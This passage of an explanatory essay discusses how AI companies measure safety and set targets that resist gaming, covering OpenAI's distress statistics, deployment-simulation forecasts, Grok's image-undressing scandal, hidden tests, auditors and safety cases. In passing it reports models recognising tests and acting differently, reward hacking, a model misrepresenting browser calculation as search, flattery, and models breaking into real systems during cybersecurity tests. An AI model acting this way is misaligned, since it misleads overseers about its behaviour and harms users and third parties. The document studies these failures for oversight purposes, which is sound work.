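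Facebook replied that the low estimates left out posts that it hadn't removed but had shown to fewer people, and that prevalence was a better measure. By its count, hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, roughly half the level nine months earlier. Prevalence is the better measure because reviewers estimate it from a sample of everything users see, including what the software missed. But it can also fall because people watch more harmless videos, and a low average can hide a lot of abuse aimed at one group.

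### How often chatbots meet distress

Chatbot companies have begun to publish their own prevalence figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of three problems. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society's figure for that time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
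|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(The share of messages in the second row also includes less explicit signs of suicidal thoughts.)

The first two rows mostly measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how often it harms them. They would make bad targets, since a company could lower them by driving those people away. The share of these conversations in which ChatGPT replies badly would be a measure of safety. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update had reduced that share by 65% to 80% but didn't publish the share itself, so outsiders can't work out how many bad replies remained.

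Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It flags about 1,090 messages, nearly eleven times the true number. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the count falls by almost half, to about 590, even though just as many messages show signs of psychosis. Human checks on the flagged messages can correct much of this error. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

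Counts of confirmed misuse have a similar weakness. Wired reported that OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. Abuse may have increased, but the number of users had also grown, and a company that searches harder finds more. A target to reduce such reports would penalize the staff who search for abuse.

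Anthropic has published figures closer to a measure of harm. In January 2026 its researchers estimated that roughly 1 in 1,300 of the Claude conversations they studied had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. They judged the potential for harm because they couldn't see what users did afterwards.

### Three measures of the same update

OpenAI's update is a rare case where a leading and a lagging indicator cover the same change. OpenAI scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on difficult test conversations and estimated the rate of bad replies in real traffic. It also asked clinicians to compare the new version with GPT-4o.

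| Area | Fewer failures on the evaluation | Fewer bad replies in real traffic | Fewer bad replies according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

All nine figures show improvement, which is good evidence that the model improved, but the sizes of the gains are less certain. OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad replies in training, the evaluation and the traffic estimate, so a mistake in a guide could affect all three. The clinicians are a more independent check, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time and their baseline was a different model.

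The evaluation probably exaggerated two of the gains. OpenAI built it around cases its existing models handled badly. A different model that was no better overall would score higher on this set because it would fail on partly different cases. A company with a target of 90% on such a test could meet it with less improvement than the score suggests.

### Do evaluations predict failures in real use?

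OpenAI has also tested whether its pre-release evaluations forecast what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared two methods on models in the GPT-5 series. The first used OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The second simulated deployment by taking a representative sample of recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply, and having the new model write another. The researchers used the share of bad replies as the forecast.

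OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging prompts predicted the right direction in seven cases, about as well as a coin toss, and simulated deployment did so in 12. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise comparison. Still, the paper notes that OpenAI uses the challenging prompts for system cards and launch decisions. A team could meet a target on those prompts while the same problem became more common among users.

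Models' ability to recognize tests may partly explain why artificial evaluations in general predict poorly. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all examples from some traditional evaluations. Test recognition explains less about the challenging prompts, because they came from real users.

The simulation also had serious failures. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They traced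 most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

OpenAI estimates that even an accurate simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. The challenging prompts and human attackers are still needed for rare and severe harms, but they can't be expected to forecast everyday rates. Outsiders can run the simulation less accurately on public conversations, where its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data.

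### Harms outside the targets

Some harms don't appear in any forecast because nobody has chosen to measure them. From the middle of 2025, people used the Grok account on the social network X to undress women and girls in photographs. They replied to a picture with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered image publicly. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, cites a count of nearly 6,700 sexualised images an hour by early January 2026 in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Some of the images showed children. Several governments opened investigations, and some blocked the service.

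xAI's published limits at the time covered lying under pressure and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok could have met both perfectly throughout the scandal. This harm was easy to foresee, since apps that undress people in photographs already existed, and a tester could have tried the bikini request in a minute. The lagging evidence was available for months as well, and much of it was public. But xAI had no published target that would have made the number of such images anyone's problem.

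xAI's response also shows why time to fix a fault is a weak target by itself. The company limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and by 15 January it had restricted the account's ability to edit pictures of real people. The fault would have counted as fixed if either date had been used as the end point, but testers from Common Sense Media could still produce revealing images of real people with a free account.

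Other failures are harder to anticipate. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only once the public uses a model. She looks for them in users' responses, since a user who objects to a reply may have noticed a fault the company has no test for. This method will miss harms that please the user, such as flattery, and harms to people outside the conversation, as happened with Grok.

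In the summer of 2026, testing itself caused harm. Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Earlier evaluations had not predicted this behaviour. Most measured whether a model could carry out an attack or would help a criminal with one, not whether it would stop when its target turned out to be real.

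Companies can turn such incidents into new tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote evaluations based on the failures. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made its behaviour safer in real use. Safety researchers have struggled to demonstrate this connection between leading and lagging indicators in refineries. OpenAI's account, however, covers only one model and the kinds of failure it had already seen.

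## Setting targets that are harder to game

A company that turns an incident into a new evaluation also gives staff a new number to aim at. It could avoid this by setting no numerical targets, but it would lose a lot.

### The case for and against numbers

A numeric target gives departments with different managers the same goal, which is what Anthropic wanted from its Roadmap. Safety staff can also cite it at a release meeting to counter a successful A/B test. It also makes failure visible, as xAI's limit on dishonesty did.

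The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. It also recommends measurable thresholds for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. But numerical thresholds aren't enough by themselves. The institute called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. xAI still had its numerical limits when the institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June.

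In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), Gasser and colleagues argue against relying on fixed measures. They say evaluations are part of the same competitive system as the models, so developers and models adapt to whatever evaluators look for, and a better benchmark helps only temporarily. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone asking it to.

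They propose three changes. First, oversight should specify a process instead of a numerical target. For example, a platform that now maximises engagement would hold regular reviews in which engineers, independent researchers and affected users ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Second, evaluators should use several measures that constrain one another, without merging them into one score. Third, when a measure stops working, overseers should find out why before replacing it. They would also give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it would be invalid unless someone had rechecked it.

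Running a test doesn't change a model's weights, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation "while they are being evaluated". The score affects the model only if developers train on the test or something like it, or use the score to choose between checkpoints. A company can decide not to do these things, so measures don't inevitably decay in this way.

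Relying on process also makes promises harder to check. A company can hold a review, hear that its model is harmful and release it anyway, and outsiders may learn only that the review took place. The proposals to use several measures and to set expiry dates have less of this problem because a company can combine them with numerical targets.

### Hidden and refreshed tests

A hidden test mainly guards against leaked test prompts. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses one in AILuminate. It gives developers about 12,000 practice prompts and keeps a similar number hidden for the official grade. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that gave harmful answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 3% of the hidden ones would almost certainly have learned something specific to the practice set, since chance rarely produces a gap of more than 0.4 percentage points on sets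 this large.

The best evidence that held-out tests work is that they have caught problems. For example, Anthropic's held-out audit showed that training on blackmail scenarios had improved little besides the blackmail score.

But Manheim (2020) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that people can work out a secret measure from what earns rewards, and that managers who are judged by the results may leak it. He thinks secrecy works best when the measure is used once and then changed, as with school exams, although pupils who know the usual types of question still have an advantage. An AI company can learn the questions even more easily if its model runs only on its own servers, because the tester has to send the prompts there. A contract can forbid the company to keep them, but an outsider would struggle to check whether it had complied.

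A company can also benefit from luck, without seeing the prompts, by submitting forty checkpoints and releasing the one that scores best. Limiting the company to one or two submissions per release would prevent most of this. New prompts make scores harder to compare over time, so the tester should run the previous model on them too. Keeping prompts secret and replacing them will not reveal the kinds of failure that the grader misses.

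### Paired measures

Pairing the harmful-answer rate with the false-refusal rate stops a team from reaching its target with a model that refuses everything. Chemical plant regulators recommend paired measures for a similar reason. In Manheim's example from schools, science and art count for nothing if reading and arithmetic each make up half of the score. Adding even a crude measure of a neglected goal can therefore help.

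He also warns that extra measures are useless if people can exploit all of them in the same way. For example, adding a history exam to a mathematics exam doesn't help if pupils can cheat in both. Similarly, a model that recognises when it is being tested could refuse the harmful prompts and answer the legitimate ones, then behave differently in real use.

Averaging the two rates would undo the benefit of pairing them, so each needs its own limit. But every additional limit is another chance for a good model to fail. If a company uses ten independent measures and a good model has a 5% chance of failing each one through bad luck, about 40% of good models will fail at least one. Two or three well-chosen measures will probably work better than ten.

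### Safety margins

A safety margin makes a model less likely to meet a target by luck. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its model answers fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. In a random sample of 1,000 such prompts, the model may answer at most 12, or 1.2%. A model with a true rate of 2.5% would meet this limit only 0.3% of the time, but it would score below 2% on the same test 13% of the time.

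The margin also blocks many acceptable models. A model that gives harmful answers at a true rate of 1.5% would fail about 73% of the time. A larger test blocks fewer acceptable models. With 5,000 prompts, the company can allow 83 harmful answers, or 1.7%, and the same model would pass about 84% of the time.

Manheim thinks limits can reduce over-optimisation, because a team that has met the limit has less reason to keep improving its score. But he also describes how a limit can become a target. After regulators capped the hours airline crews may work, airlines tried to schedule people as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may now be more tired than before. An AI company with a 2% limit and a model at 0.5% could likewise decide it has room to loosen its safeguards. It could prevent this by adding a rule that no release may be significantly worse than the last. Grok 4.1, which passed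 xAI's limit but was more dishonest than Grok 4, might have broken such a rule.

A margin calculated this way covers only chance. It doesn't help if the prompts are unrealistic or the grader is wrong.

### Investigations instead of rewards

Paying staff a bonus for a low rate of harmful answers gives them a reason to make the number look good. A company can instead set a threshold for the rate and have someone read the model's replies and explain what happened whenever the rate goes above it. This should weaken the incentive to game the number, because a bad result takes some of the staff's time but doesn't reduce their pay.

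Surprisingly good results deserve an investigation too. A rule requiring one would have made xAI find out how much of its sudden drop in measured dishonesty came from the new grading. Gasser and colleagues list other warning signs, including a benchmark that suddenly becomes too easy and gains that don't appear in real use.

The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from case studies in industrial safety. The main danger is that managers start using the threshold for something else. Researchers developed the phonics check that British schools give six-year-olds, and found it useful for identifying children at risk of reading problems. According to Manheim, it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools. A company can keep investigation results out of appraisals and bonuses, but a manager who has seen a bad score will probably remember it when deciding on a promotion.

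### A veto for findings without a number

After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, because some problems have no score yet. Such a rule needs to name who can block a launch, or everyone will assume that someone else would have objected.

With the invented numbers from that case, testers would object to 19.5% of updates. A company with 20 updates a year would face about four objections, about one of them over a serious problem. This evidence is too weak to justify a permanent veto, but a one-week delay would give staff time to collect better evidence. Executives who then overrule the testers should have to explain why in writing.

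A veto is most likely to fail when someone can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. But the people who hold the veto can be wrong too. Manheim notes that staff can game human judgement by currying favour, and that employees who rate one another may start to fight over the results.

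### Change logs and safety cases

A change log is a remedy for misleading comparisons. When a company changes a test, it should run the old and new models on both versions. Suppose it reports that harmful answers fell from 4% to 2%, and the full results are these:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 2.2% |
| New model | 3.7% | 2% |

Nearly all of the reported fall came from the new test. That test may still be better, but the model hardly improved. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Roadmap, though a log doesn't stop a company from weakening its goals. Gasser and colleagues point to a stronger practice in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration uses plans that specify in advance how an AI-enabled device may change and how its maker will validate each change. An AI company could similarly write down what would justify a new grader before it knows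 which grader would let its next model pass.

A safety case addresses doubts about a test's validity because its writers have to explain why the result means that the model is safe in use. For a harmful-answer rate of 1.8%, they would have to show, with evidence beyond the score itself, that the prompts resemble real requests, that the grader catches harmful replies, and that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test.

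OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" but said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. A safety case would have to explain why these safeguards are enough.

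There is little evidence yet about how well safety cases work for AI, and they have failed badly elsewhere. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. An AI company in a hurry to launch could easily do the same. It should pay someone, preferably from outside the company, to look for flaws in its safety case.

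### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators used to mostly get access to a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late because a model can do damage while only staff are using it. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and that models may recognise the tests. Apollo has an interest because it does this kind of work, but the testing incidents of summer 2026 support its first point.

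In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside the companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate serious findings. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), over 100 signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

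OpenAI began its embedded assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work. This matters because a report that finds no problems means much less if the evaluators couldn't examine everything they wanted to.

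Transluce, a research lab, has the assignment most relevant to safety targets. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, rather than producing another score, to see how well those evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and approved of the choice of evaluators, but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also adopt the company's point of view.

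### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses the tests?

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the company can hire someone else next year. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for evaluators to refuse payments that depend on their findings and to have no other significant business with AI companies. These conditions would remove the worst conflicts, but evaluators would still want to be rehired.

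There is good evidence from pollution control that independent auditing matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. Factory emissions are also much easier to measure than the safety of a model.

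AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let somebody else assign the auditors. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't work this way. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said the companies agreed to internal risk reviews and to outside auditors, whose reports their boards will independently review. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

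These are mostly activity goals, which a company can meet by signing a contract and holding a meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring dates are still a reasonable first step, since auditors can't find anything until they start work. A later deadline for publishing their first reports would be a better test.

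The choice of tests matters as much as the auditor's fee. If a company gives an auditor its 1,000 prompts and asks for a check of its 1.8% figure, the auditor can confirm the figure without learning that the model fails in 9% of long conversations. OpenAI says that some of its outside testing is open-ended, with teams using their own methods. This is better, but the company can still influence the result through how much time and access it gives them. An auditor should be able to choose some tests freely and see a list of every evaluation the company ran.

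California's SB 53 gives the government part of the checking role. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the law as an attempt to get better evidence without fixing technical rules too early. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then verify the claims. The report warns that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluations and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

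California has not yet settled how detailed a framework must be. This matters for targets because the threat of fines gives companies a reason to promise little. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and Europe, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current law. The split may just be tidy drafting, but if companies move their more ambitious promises out of the documents that the law covers, regulators will be left verifying the easy ones. California could reduce this incentive by requiring every framework to include certain measures, such as both refusal rates, and letting companies set the values.

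### The AI Safety Index as a target

Outside scores can pressure companies that would never set such targets themselves. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

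A company could easily adopt a target of a B in the next edition. Some ways of raising its grade, such as testing more thoroughly for dangerous abilities, would improve safety. Others would do much less, such as answering the index's own survey or endorsing a statement on superintelligence, which are both indicators. If the six areas had equal weight, and so did the ten indicators in the survey's area, going from the lowest grade to the highest on the survey indicator would add about 0.07 to the total score. That gain is small, but it is larger than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

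The index also includes public safety benchmarks, including AIR-Bench, on which several models did worse when researchers replaced the prompts. A company could therefore raise its grade by training on prompts like the benchmark's, without making its model much safer.

The experts choose their own weights, so a company can't calculate the easiest way to raise its grade. This makes the index harder to game, but also harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between editions, which could reflect changes at the company, new indicators or stricter reviewers. The institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can see trends, but this also gives companies time to learn them. It could keep a stable core and add a few new indicators that it doesn't announce in advance.

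### Redesigning the 2% target

Under the original target, a model should answer fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. The new version below applies to the complete product, including its system prompt and filters. Its numbers are invented but realistic.

| Part | New rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | At most 83 on 5,000 hidden prompts, some of them in long conversations | New prompts for each major release |
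| False refusals | At most 38 on 5,000 legitimate prompts about sensitive subjects | As above, and a safe model can fail |
| Grader | People reread 600 replies that the grader passed | About 50 hours at five minutes each |
| Investigation | Staff explain any severe failure and any sudden change, good or bad | Time spent on false alarms |
| Veto | Either of two named testers can delay release by a week | About three unnecessary delays in 20 updates |
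| Changes | The company publishes old and new models' scores on old and new tests | Extra test runs and some embarrassment |
| Safety case | The company explains why the results should hold in real use, then checks a sample of real conversations | Expert time and some loss of users' privacy |
| Auditor | An outside body assigns the auditor, who writes the prompts and tests one final candidate | A fee and less control over the launch date |

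The limit of 83 gives 95% confidence that the measured rate is really below 2%, and the limit of 38 does the same for a false-refusal rate of 1%. The people who reread the passes look for mistakes that nobody had a reason to find under the old target. If they find none in 600, probably fewer than 0.5% of the replies the grader passes are harmful. The true harmful-answer rate could still be close to 2.5%, so a company that needs to be sure it is below 2% would have to read more replies or set a lower limit.

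Writing prompts is the largest direct expense. If each takes 15 minutes to write and check, 10,000 prompts take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work. A large AI company can afford this several times a year, but a small one probably can't and would need to share a test with other companies. Minor updates could use a smaller set, although the GPT-4o update seemed minor and still caused a serious problem.

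Engineers also can't read the model's failures on the hidden prompts before release, even though those replies would help them fix it. They need a separate set of prompts for everyday work, and the auditor can give them the hidden set once it has been replaced. To have about a 95% chance of passing, they have to aim for a true harmful-answer rate of about 1.4%, which may make the model wrongly refuse more requests.

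The new target is also much harder to explain than "fewer than 2%". A company could meet six of the eight rules and announce that it had broadly succeeded. The policy should therefore require a model to meet all eight before release, and require the company to make any exception public.
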